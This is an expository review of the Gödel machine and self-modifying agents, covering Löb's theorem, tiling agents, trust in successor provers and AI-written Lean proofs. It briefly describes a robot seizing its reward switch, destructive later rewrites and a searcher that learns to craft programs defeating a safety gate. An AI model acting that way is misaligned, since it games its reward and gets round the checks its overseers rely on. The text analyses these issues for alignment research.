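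A consistent system can also prove falsehoods about numbers. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore creates no contradiction. Suppose a machine with an unlimited lifetime must make a final choice between a job worth 1 unit and a search worth 10 units if it ever finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. With the added axiom, the machine can prove that the search will succeed, so it gives up the job and searches forever.

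Consistency is enough when both sides of the target theorem are finite calculations. This is the case if the lifetime is finite, nothing is random, and correct axioms fully describe the hardware, the starting state and the environment. A system with ordinary arithmetic can prove the true result of any such calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved a false one. But in general, the global optimality theorem requires the assumption that A is sound, at least for target theorems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption when it treats the Gödel machine as a check that every update must pass.

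### Undecidability and no free lunch

Schmidhuber replies to common objections, several of which concern known limits on computation. One such limit is Rice's theorem (1953), which is about properties of the function a program computes, not how the program computes it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

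No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it prints 1 when its input is 0. For any program p, one can write a program q that ignores its input, runs p, and prints 1 if p halts. Then q prints 1 on input 0 exactly when p halts, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

Schmidhuber answers the objection that, by Rice's theorem, a machine cannot recognise improvements. He replies that the machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, and that the theorem's infinite range of inputs is irrelevant to a machine that meets only a limited number of events. The reply succeeds, mainly because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A Gödel machine needs a proof about one candidate, and people often prove things about particular programs.

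Rice's theorem also does not apply directly to a rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher without changing its results, because both versions compute the same function. Similar arguments show, however, that many questions about running time are undecidable too. Because the machine relies on proofs, it misses good rewrites, and it misses infinitely many under a simple measure of success that Moser and colleagues analyse.

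Blum's theorem that some tasks have no fastest program raises a different objection to the machine's optimality. Schmidhuber again replies that the machine ignores what it cannot prove. This answers the objection because the Global Optimality Theorem does not guarantee the fastest program. Each of Blum's speed-ups can also fail on finitely many inputs, and a machine with a limited lifetime may never receive an input large enough to benefit.

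David Wolpert and William Macready's no free lunch theorems, published in 1997, show that no search method is better than another on average over all problems of a certain kind. Suppose a program has to find a full box among three, each of which is either full or empty, and all eight combinations are equally likely. Whatever order it opens the boxes in, it finds a full one on the first try in four of the eight cases, on the second in two and on the third in one.

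Schmidhuber points out that the no free lunch theorems cover only problems drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set. He is right, and the Global Optimality Theorem would hold even for such problems. No order of opening the boxes is better than another, so a machine whose proof system is sound could not prove a target theorem for changing the order. It could still prove that a faster program for the same order saves time, because the no free lunch theorems do not count computing time. It could prefer one order to another only if its axioms made some combinations more likely than others.

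### False rewards, later damage and human limits

Schmidhuber answers the worry about bogus utility functions by saying that the machine must judge any replacement by its present one. This works for changes to the software, but it does not protect the source of the rewards. A robot that holds down the switch controlling its reward signal increases its utility as its present utility function defines it. The target theorem for this plan can therefore be true even if the programmer wanted something else.

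The target theorem also mentions only the next rewrite, which leaves open what prevents later ones from being destructive. Schmidhuber replies that the machine makes a rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the later rewrites it affects. This holds for their combined result, but not necessarily for each one. Suppose a rewrite doubles the reward to 2 units per step but installs a careless checking routine, which at step 900 accepts a change that stops the machine for good. The total reward is 1,800 units. If the machine can prove that waiting would earn less, it makes the rewrite even though the later change is disastrous. A version with a careful checking routine would earn 2 units per step to the end, but waiting for it would be worthwhile only if it arrived before step 200.

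Schmidhuber's most general defence is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This is his weakest reply, because a statement that is unprovable in the axiom system A may be provable in a stronger one. People can adopt a new axiom, such as the consistency of A, without first deriving it from the old ones. A Gödel machine can also change its axioms, but only after proving within A that the change raises its utility.

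People also adopt many improvements without proof. A programmer who times two sorting routines on a thousand typical files and keeps the faster one has good evidence but no proof. A Gödel machine could record the same timings and derive an expected gain from them, but only if its axioms connect past timings with future ones. Schmidhuber suggests that humans had better be probabilistic Gödel machines, but adds that they seem to handle uncertainty in a way that differs substantially from traditional logic and expectation calculus. This difference makes the comparison less convincing.

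### What self-modification cannot add

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, identifies a limit that rewriting cannot remove. Lu considers which yes-or-no tasks programs can decide with unlimited time and memory and access to a given source of answers, such as a database. A self-modifying agent's state includes its solver, its evaluator and the program that improves them. If each change of state is computable with the help of the source, a single fixed program with the same source can simulate the agent's whole history and give the same final answer. The agent can therefore decide only tasks that some fixed program with that source can also decide. In particular, it cannot decide, for every program that uses the source, whether that program halts.

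This argument applies to Gödel machines because their state includes both the proof searcher and the candidate programs. As Lu notes, proving that a rewrite raises utility is different from proving that the machine can now decide a task outside its class. The argument also requires the choice of each new solver to be computable. For any single yes-or-no question, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct, but choosing between them can be as hard as the original task.

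An agent that passes its questions to a more powerful source can decide more tasks without changing its own code. If a Gödel machine gained a new ability by reading that source's answers, the ability would come from the source and not from rewriting its own code.

The result does not limit practical progress. In Lu's example, an agent keeps adding answers to a stored table and can answer more and more questions quickly, but it stays in the same class. A rewrite that reduces a century of computing to one second would also leave the agent in the same class, but could greatly increase a Gödel machine's utility.

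### An equivalent machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe another self-modifying design and prove that one version of it is equivalent to the Gödel machine. Their introspective self-improvement program contains a description of itself from which it can reconstruct its full text. In each round, it simulates itself for a limited number of steps and passes a record of the simulation to an evaluator. A modifier then writes the next version. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, implies that programs that can access their own text in this way exist.

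The general design allows many evaluators and modifiers, including genetic algorithms. For the equivalence, Zhang and colleagues use an evaluator that accepts a rewrite only if the record contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time t₁ has not yet passed. Their modifier is Schmidhuber's bias-optimal proof searcher, and they add his axioms and utility function. They call two machines rewrite-equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to the environment between rewrites. With these choices, every Gödel machine has a rewrite-equivalent introspective program, and vice versa.

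This is not very surprising, because the two acceptance rules are the same by definition. The result shows that one can write a Gödel machine as a loop of self-simulation. It does not show that introspection alone makes rewrites globally optimal, and it gives no guarantee for a program that accepts rewrites because they did well in a short simulation. According to the paper's main text, an introspective self-improver forfeits global optimality, while an appendix proves that every rewrite of the proof-based version is globally optimal. These statements are compatible if the first applies only to programs that judge rewrites by limited simulation.

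The appendix also relies on consistency to make the target theorem true, so its proof has the same gap as Schmidhuber's. Running time is a further problem because rewrite-equivalent machines can run at different speeds. Simulating a program usually takes longer than running it, and a Gödel machine's utility depends on how many steps it has left. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and each simulated step takes ten real ones, so the introspective program has time for only 100 simulated steps. A rewrite that takes 200 steps to produce a net gain is then worthwhile for the Gödel machine but not for the introspective program. Axioms that correctly described the slower machine would rule out this rewrite, so the two machines would no longer make the same rewrites.

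## Whether a proof-based machine can trust its own rewritten prover

The Global Optimality Theorem requires the axiom system A to be sound. A person studying a Gödel machine can assume this, but the machine may need the same assumption when it evaluates a replacement for its proof searcher. The new searcher will make further rewrites based on proofs that the machine does not yet have. To calculate the value of those rewrites, the machine may have to establish that whatever A proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that a consistent system cannot in general prove this about itself.

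### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Suppose T has no proof of Goldbach's conjecture. By Löb's theorem, T then cannot prove even the weaker statement that if the conjecture has a proof in T, it is true.

The proof uses a sentence L, constructed so that T proves L to be equivalent to "□L → φ".

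1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together, L and □L give φ. So if T proves L, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out the argument of step 1 itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. With step 2, this gives □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and step 3, T proves φ.

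If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the consistency of T, and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The limit applies to proofs that nobody has yet produced. A machine that already has a proof of φ can check it line by line and accept φ, but it can't guarantee in advance that whatever it proves later will be true.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for designs that "tile", meaning that an agent will approve a successor of the same design, which will approve another, and so on. But an agent usually can't predict what a cleverer successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about such successors, and points out that an agent able to predict their actions in detail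 would already be as clever as they are. The agent has to rely instead on general facts, such as that the successor acts only on valid proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, turned this into a small model in 2014. An agent makes one observation, o, and chooses one action, a, whose expected utility is EU(o, a). It has three parts:

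- The fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. It can be as simple as doing nothing.
- The suggester is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. It proposes an action a, together with a proof in T that EU(o, a) is at least as high as the expected utility of the default action.
- The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

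Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

Rewriting itself is an action like any other. Suppose action a would leave the agent with a new suggester and a new fallback policy, and with a verifier that accepts proofs in a system T′. To approve a, the agent needs to prove three things in T:

1. The expected utility of a is the average, over the possible next observations, of what the new agent will achieve.
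2. If the new agent always took its new default action, the result would be at least as good as the old default action.
3. The new agent never does worse than its new default action.

(The model also allows for a chance that something in the outside world interferes with the agent, so that it no longer observes and acts in the usual way. This only adds a term to the average.)

Suppose the old default action has an expected utility of 0.5. Two next observations are equally likely, and the new default actions would earn 0.7 after one and 0.4 after the other, an average of 0.55. If the third condition holds, the rewrite is worth at least 0.55, so the agent should make it. But if the new agent accepted a false theorem after the first observation and earned 0.1 instead of 0.7, the average would be only 0.25.

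### The step that fails

Fallenstein and Soares assume the first two conditions, which are about the environment. The third is about the new agent's reasoning. In the obvious argument for it, the old agent first reads the new agent's code and proves that the new agent will either take its default action or have a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good as the default. The old agent must then infer from the existence of a proof in T′ that the chosen action really is at least as good.

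If T′ is the same system as T, Löb's theorem blocks this step. T could take it for every observation and action only if T already proved that every action is at least as good as the new default. Fallenstein and Soares note that the new fallback policy would then have to be the worst possible one. The argument therefore fails for any sensible fallback policy, and the agent cannot use it to justify a rewrite that its programmers can see is safe.

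Other arguments may still be available. If there are few observations and the new agent is simple, the old agent can calculate what the new one will do in each case and check every action separately. But then the old agent works out all of its successor's decisions in advance, so it gains little from a cleverer successor.

### A Gödel machine with a slightly different searcher

Fallenstein and Soares apply their argument to a Gödel machine, G1, that will by default become G2, which has the same proof searcher. (They count doing nothing as a machine rewriting itself into an identical one.) To instead become G2′, a copy of G2 with a slightly altered proof searcher, G1 must prove that G2′ will obtain at least as much utility as G2. The natural argument is that G2′ will make only rewrites that it has proved useful. This argument works only if G1 can show that what G2′ proves is true.

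The other side of the target theorem raises a second problem, because G1 cannot prove that its axiom system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, G2 could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, and it might happen to choose the best one. G1 can't rule this out, so it can't prove that some other rewrite is strictly better than becoming G2. This second problem disappears when the axioms limit what any program can earn, as in the lever example.

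The target theorem for G2′ is still provable in some cases despite Löb's theorem. When both sides are finite calculations, the machine can work through the two futures step by step, but on the same hardware this takes at least as long as the futures themselves would. Löb's theorem rules out the short general argument, and there is usually not enough time for the step-by-step calculation.

### The button that nobody presses

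Adding the missing premise as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. One can write down a system T whose axioms include every statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves every φ, so it would justify any rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. An agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave it until the next step, and it presses by default. If the agent trusts its own future proofs, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it doesn't need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

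If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without any axiom of self-trust, it cannot complete this argument, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects ZFC from the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A deadline would block the informal argument, because the last agent before the deadline cannot leave the button for another agent to press. It would not fix the axiom of self-trust, because the axiom makes the system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can also prove that the last agent need not press the button.

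Using probabilities does not automatically avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* finds a similar failure in agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. The oracle must assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed, but it is still possible that no agent ever presses it.

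### Towers of theories

An agent can avoid self-trust by giving each successor a different formal system. In the simplest scheme, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, T0 is ZFC, and each T(n+1) is Tn plus axioms stating that whatever Tn proves is true. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7's axioms let the agent conclude that whatever T6 proves is true, which is the step that failed before. That successor can approve one that uses T5, and so on.

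After seven such rewrites, the agent is using T0 and can't justify another in this way. Starting at a higher level only delays this. An agent that started at level 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a minute would run out of rewrites in less than two years. The starting level can also be infinite, but every descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, T1 can prove that T0 is consistent, but T0 can't.

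The levels would have to go up for the rewrites to continue indefinitely. But if each Tn simply had axioms stating that everything T(n+1) proves is true, every theory in the sequence would be inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a T0 proof turns it into a T1 proof, so T0 could prove that T1 proves everything T0 does. Since T0's axioms state that everything T1 proves is true, T0 could then prove the same of itself, which would make it inconsistent.

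Herreshoff prevented this by having Tn trust T(n+1) only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger system, such as ZFC. A computer can check this condition for any given n, but the theories in the sequence cannot prove it for all n, so they cannot shift the indices. However, T0 can prove that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent, which is presumably false. This design, called Marcello's Waterfall, is also subject to the procrastination paradox, according to the workshop summary *Vingean Reflection*.

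Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories, which prove only true statements. Each theory Tn can show that what T(n+1) proves is true, but only for statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ) holds", where a program can decide ψ(ℓ) for each ℓ. One such statement is "for every ℓ, the machine does not destroy the world in its first ℓ steps". If a statement of this form is false, a finite calculation can show that it is. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form, because a finite period without a press cannot rule out a later one.

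Comparisons of utility can be put in the required form if later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The target theorem then becomes the statement that, for all finite times s and t, the new action's weighted reward up to s, plus the most it could still earn after s, is at least the default action's weighted reward up to t. For example, if the new action earns nothing in its first two steps, its total can be at most 1/4. If the default action earns a reward of 1 at the first step, its total is already 1/2, which refutes the claim that the new action is at least as good.

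For an agent with an unlimited lifetime, this solution therefore requires discounting. A Gödel machine whose lifetime is finite and known does not need it if a program can calculate the expected rewards exactly. Every comparison is then a finite calculation and already has the right form, so the restriction on statements is less of a problem for Schmidhuber's machine than the need to change theories. With any of these ascending sequences, the agent must move to the next theory at every step, and it never trusts an exact copy of itself. According to *Vingean Reflection*, most agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. An agent with an ascending sequence avoids this only by rewriting itself every time it examines its own code.

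### Trust that runs for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a solution, now called model polymorphism, that lets the successor keep the same rule for accepting rewrites. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented it in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic.

For one level of trust, HOL4 can prove that everything proved by an internal copy of its logic is true, but only with the extra assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, cannot prove there is one. The internal copy is not allowed to use this assumption, so it is the weaker system, as Gödel's theorem requires. Two levels of trust need two such cardinals, one larger than the other, and each further level needs another, larger one.

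Fallenstein and Kumar then replace the fixed number of levels with a variable, t. Their example is an operating system that can install new versions of itself, including new rules for installing versions. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely through t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to prove safe, so the rule needs no countdown and every version can use it unchanged.

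The countdown is now in the assumptions that people make about the system. To conclude that the first version will be safe through seven updates, they have to assume seven nested cardinals. For any number of updates, they have to assume arbitrarily long nested sequences. Assuming a single Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind that set theorists often study, would be enough. Few people would reject an operating system because they doubted large cardinals, so the need for these assumptions is mainly a philosophical problem.

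The remaining weakness is that an agent of this kind trusts a copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. *Vingean Reflection* gives the case of an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy that has already worked out the answer. Copying the answer would save time, but the agent cannot trust it. (A commenter warned against making imitation too easy, since anyone could then tell the agent that it was about to take some action, and it would conclude that the action was safe.)

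An agent can also have trouble trusting theorems it proved in the past. Suppose it proves a theorem and, to save memory, writes it in a notebook without the proof. When it later reads the entry, it can conclude that the theorem has a proof, but in most of these designs Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. A Gödel machine that deletes proofs to save storage could have the same problem. Nik Weaver proposed letting an agent that believes "φ is provable" act as if φ were true, without believing φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle.

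Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, reported on an attempt to build a complete suggester-verifier agent that could approve its own successors. The agent was meant to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can inspect, build and reprogram one another. They had designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. One difficulty was that the suggester's proofs had to contain a copy of Botworld, the utility function and all the machinery of model polymorphism, and the time needed grew faster than the number of definitions. They judged that the agent was possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it used.

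### Comparing futures instead of certifying a logic

The target theorem compares two possible futures and includes no claim about soundness. A machine can sometimes prove that one future is at least as good as the other without knowing whether the theorems it later proves will be true.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows this with a toy model. A program X is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or given the code of another program, Y, and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can find out whether any given statement is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA). The versions of X below all say yes to chocolate and differ only in their rule for accepting successors.

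| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | X wins but can never change |
| Y has the same code as X | Yes | X wins but rejects even a trivial change |
| PA proves that Y wins | No | X wins but cannot approve its own design |
| PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins" | Yes | X accepts every program and loses |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | X wins and can approve many changes |

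The fourth rule fails because of Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "if X wins, then Y wins". If PA proves S, then X accepts Y, and X can win only if Y does too, so S is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, whatever program Y is.

In the fifth rule, losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in fewer steps than itself, so it accepts itself. X also wins if PA is sound. It cannot lose in one step, so no program it accepts can lose in one step, and X therefore cannot lose in two steps. The same reasoning rules out losing in any larger number of steps. X never has to prove that PA is sound or that X will win.

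Some real systems already change their provers on similar grounds. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover whose users can replace its whole proof checker if they supply a proof that the old checker could prove every theorem the new one accepts. If the old checker was sound, so is the new one, and Milawa does not have to prove that either is sound. The new checker can be much faster, but it cannot prove any additional theorems.

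Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, uses the same idea for a tower of interpreters, in which the rules for running programs at one level are data that the level above can change. Each change needs a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that existing programs will still give the same results. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4), previously an error, gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Lean rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system can also change the conditions for accepting changes, but only with the approval of the next level up. It cannot change Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, so the question of trusting a new kernel does not arise. Amin lists the theory of repeated changes like these as an open question.

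Many of a Gödel machine's rewrites leave its proof searcher unchanged. If a rewrite speeds up only the problem solver, the same searcher will run whether or not the machine makes the rewrite. Other rewrites delete the searcher, as in the lever example, so there are no later proofs to trust. For an operating system whose replacement mechanism never changes, Fallenstein and Kumar would require a simple check that the mechanism is unchanged and a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement. People would then have to verify the proof checker and justify trusting its logic only once.

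Comparing G2 and G2′ is harder when the rewrite makes the searcher faster. Suppose G2′ finds the same rewrites as G2, only sooner. The machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. G2 would make its next rewrite at step 500 and G2′ at step 400.

| Effect of the next rewrite | Total reward with G2 | Total reward with G2′ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises to 2 units per step | 1,500 | 1,600 |
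| Reward falls to 0 | 500 | 400 |

G2′ is better only if the next rewrite is useful. The machine can prove that the rewrite will come with a proof of its usefulness, but it cannot prove that this proof will be right. Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is therefore less straightforward than it looks. The machine could avoid the problem by giving the saved steps to the problem solver and making the later rewrites at their original times. If those rewrites had the same effects in both futures, G2′ would be better whether they were good or bad.

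Steunebrink, from Schmidhuber's group, acknowledged the Löbian obstacle as a possible hurdle. Schmidhuber does not seem to have replied to Fallenstein and Soares in print. He answered similar objections by saying that the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that answer also applies here. The obstacle makes a Gödel machine miss good rewrites without making it accept bad ones. But the missed rewrites may include the most valuable ones, since Schmidhuber preferred his machine to Hutter search mainly because his machine is free to improve its proof searcher.

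### Self-trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by studying agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. These agents are updateless, meaning that they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could force on itself now.

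The conditions are demanding. The environment must not punish the agent for the way it thinks, and each self-modification may fix the agent's response to only one other observation. The strongest assumption concerns the agent's estimate of its own later choice. If it will later choose between actions worth 0.6 and 0.8, it must already expect at least 0.8 from that choice, without knowing which action it will pick. If it expected only 0.7, because it might make a mistake, it would prefer to force the better action now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the principle that an agent cannot predict its successor.

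The theorem also addresses a different problem from the Gödel machine's. It explains why an agent would keep a good decision procedure, whereas G1's task is to replace its proof searcher with a better one. Replacing the searcher would affect many later decisions, but the theorem covers changes to only one decision.

Work on self-trust continues. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join this work, describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. Abram Demski's project at MATS, a research training programme, studies when one logical inductor should trust another, according to his profile on the programme's website. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs.

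An unsigned web note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to extend the 2025 theorem to agents with limited computing time. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The note argues that, under further assumptions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns from repeated decisions. But a small average error gives little protection against a single bad rewrite that the agent cannot undo. Demski and colleagues similarly argue that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself was, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

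## Whether useful rewrites can be proved in practice

The Löbian obstacle mainly affects rewrites of the proof searcher. A Gödel machine could still speed up its problem solver or reschedule its work if it could prove these changes useful. Attempts to build such a machine, and recent AI proofs of hard theorems, give some evidence of how practical it is to find such proofs.

### Building a Gödel machine

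The main attempt came from Schmidhuber's group. In 2011 Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported building a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that could run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. They said different ways of searching for proofs would lead to a family of such machines. A second paper on implementation followed in 2012, and Steunebrink described the state of the work in a 2013 interview with MIRI.

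By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, which compiles programs written in Scheme and runs them on its own virtual machine. A running program can read and change the machine's registers, which include all variables and the call stack, the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish. Sleight keeps all code in variables, so a program can also edit its own source while it runs. A process can easily cripple itself this way, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight can also schedule several processes, which a Gödel machine needs for its Solver, Searcher and Scheduler.

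Earlier self-inspecting languages assumed an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. A program would move up a level to change the rules it ran under. Steunebrink objected that an infinite tower makes the rules of the machine as a whole circular or leaves them without a foundation. This would be awkward for a Gödel machine, whose axioms must describe exactly what each step does. Sleight instead has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, and it takes a state off the stack to move up and puts one on to move down.

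Programs written in Sleight could inspect themselves at almost any moment while running, and Steunebrink considered that problem solved. The work on proofs was less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules by which it executes programs, in a program that Sleight itself runs. Searcher needs these rules to prove theorems about the code. Steunebrink also wondered how existing theorem provers would cope with proofs about running code that contains the prover itself and has limited resources. Steunebrink did not report any rewrite that a machine had proved useful and carried out.

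### Too little knowledge and too little time

Steunebrink hedged by also working on AERA, a system that keeps or discounts its components according to how well they perform. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013), co-written by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, describes the system. A prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with humans by watching people do it.

AERA's starting assumptions are hard to reconcile with a Gödel machine. Nivel and colleagues assume that the environment is too complex and changeable for anyone to describe fully in advance, and that it may enter states that neither the system nor its designers have seen. A Gödel machine can act only on what follows from its axioms and recorded observations. If no axiom connects a new kind of event with future rewards, the machine cannot prove that any response to it is worthwhile. Weaker axioms support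 fewer proofs, so the programmer has to anticipate a great deal.

The AERA team also assumes limited computing power, memory and time, and concludes that one can expect only a best effort from such a system, never optimal behaviour. This is consistent with global optimality in Schmidhuber's sense, because the target theorem does not count the time the machine has already spent on the proof. Suppose a machine has one year left, and a rewrite would save 1% of its computing time, or about 3.65 days. If the initial searcher occupies the whole machine for ten days to find the proof, the machine loses more time than the rewrite can save. The target theorem can still be true on the eleventh day, because the ten days have been spent whether or not the machine switches to the rewrite.

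*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger objection, that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial on balance, at least without restrictive assumptions about the system. Its example is a coding agent driven by a language model. A seemingly useful addition, such as a tool that runs tests, may help the agent in one setup but confuse it in another, depending on how the model was trained and what the task is. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that proofs are hard to obtain when the only evidence about a learning system comes from noisy observations.

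### What AI systems can now prove

Steunebrink's question about theorem provers looks very different in 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

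In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the full proof in less than half an hour. A Gödel machine also relies on proofs being faster to check than to find, since it may search for a long time but needs a quick and dependable check before it switches to new code.

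The Riemann hypothesis is one of several successes. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. After OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally.

Proving that a new lookup routine returns the same results as the old one should be much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, so a programmer could replace Schmidhuber's BIOPS with a language model and avoid much of the computation that blind enumeration requires. For rewrites with a precisely stated benefit, the difficulty of finding a proof is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2013.

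Some limits remain, however good the prover. Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it prints 1 on input 0 and then halts, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a gate that always reaches a decision has to accept exactly the replacements that score 1. One can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, prints 0 if the gate accepts it or 1 if the gate rejects it, and then halts. The candidate therefore scores 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. A sound gate must reject the candidate and miss a real improvement, even with such a simple measure of success. The paper's three main theorems have Lean proofs.

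A machine loses little by missing a program that someone built to defeat its gate. Such programs are more of a concern if a searcher learns how the gate works, because it could then produce them itself.

### Finding a proof and stating the theorem

A computer can check a proof only against a formal statement, and the statement may be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

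At least this mistake would be noticed when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivial to prove is more dangerous, because every proof checker would accept the proof. For example, if the statement had required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, and the theorem would be true but worthless.

Such gaps between the intended theorem and the formal one occur in practice. By Xena's count, OpenAI's October release contained 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

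Checking the formal statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. The file that states it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right was that an AI system had proved it.

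A Gödel machine would be more vulnerable to such errors than a mathematician, who can reread a theorem the next day and notice that it is the wrong one. The machine acts on a target theorem as soon as it has checked the proof, and the rewrite may delete the software that could have found the mistake.

Some rewrites have a clear specification. A compiler optimisation should leave the output of every program unchanged and reduce the number of steps. A programmer with an exact description of the hardware can write both conditions as formulas. The claim "This prompt makes the agent a better programmer" cannot be translated in this way, because it does not specify which tasks count, who judges the code, how heavily to penalise a wrong answer or which language model the agent uses.

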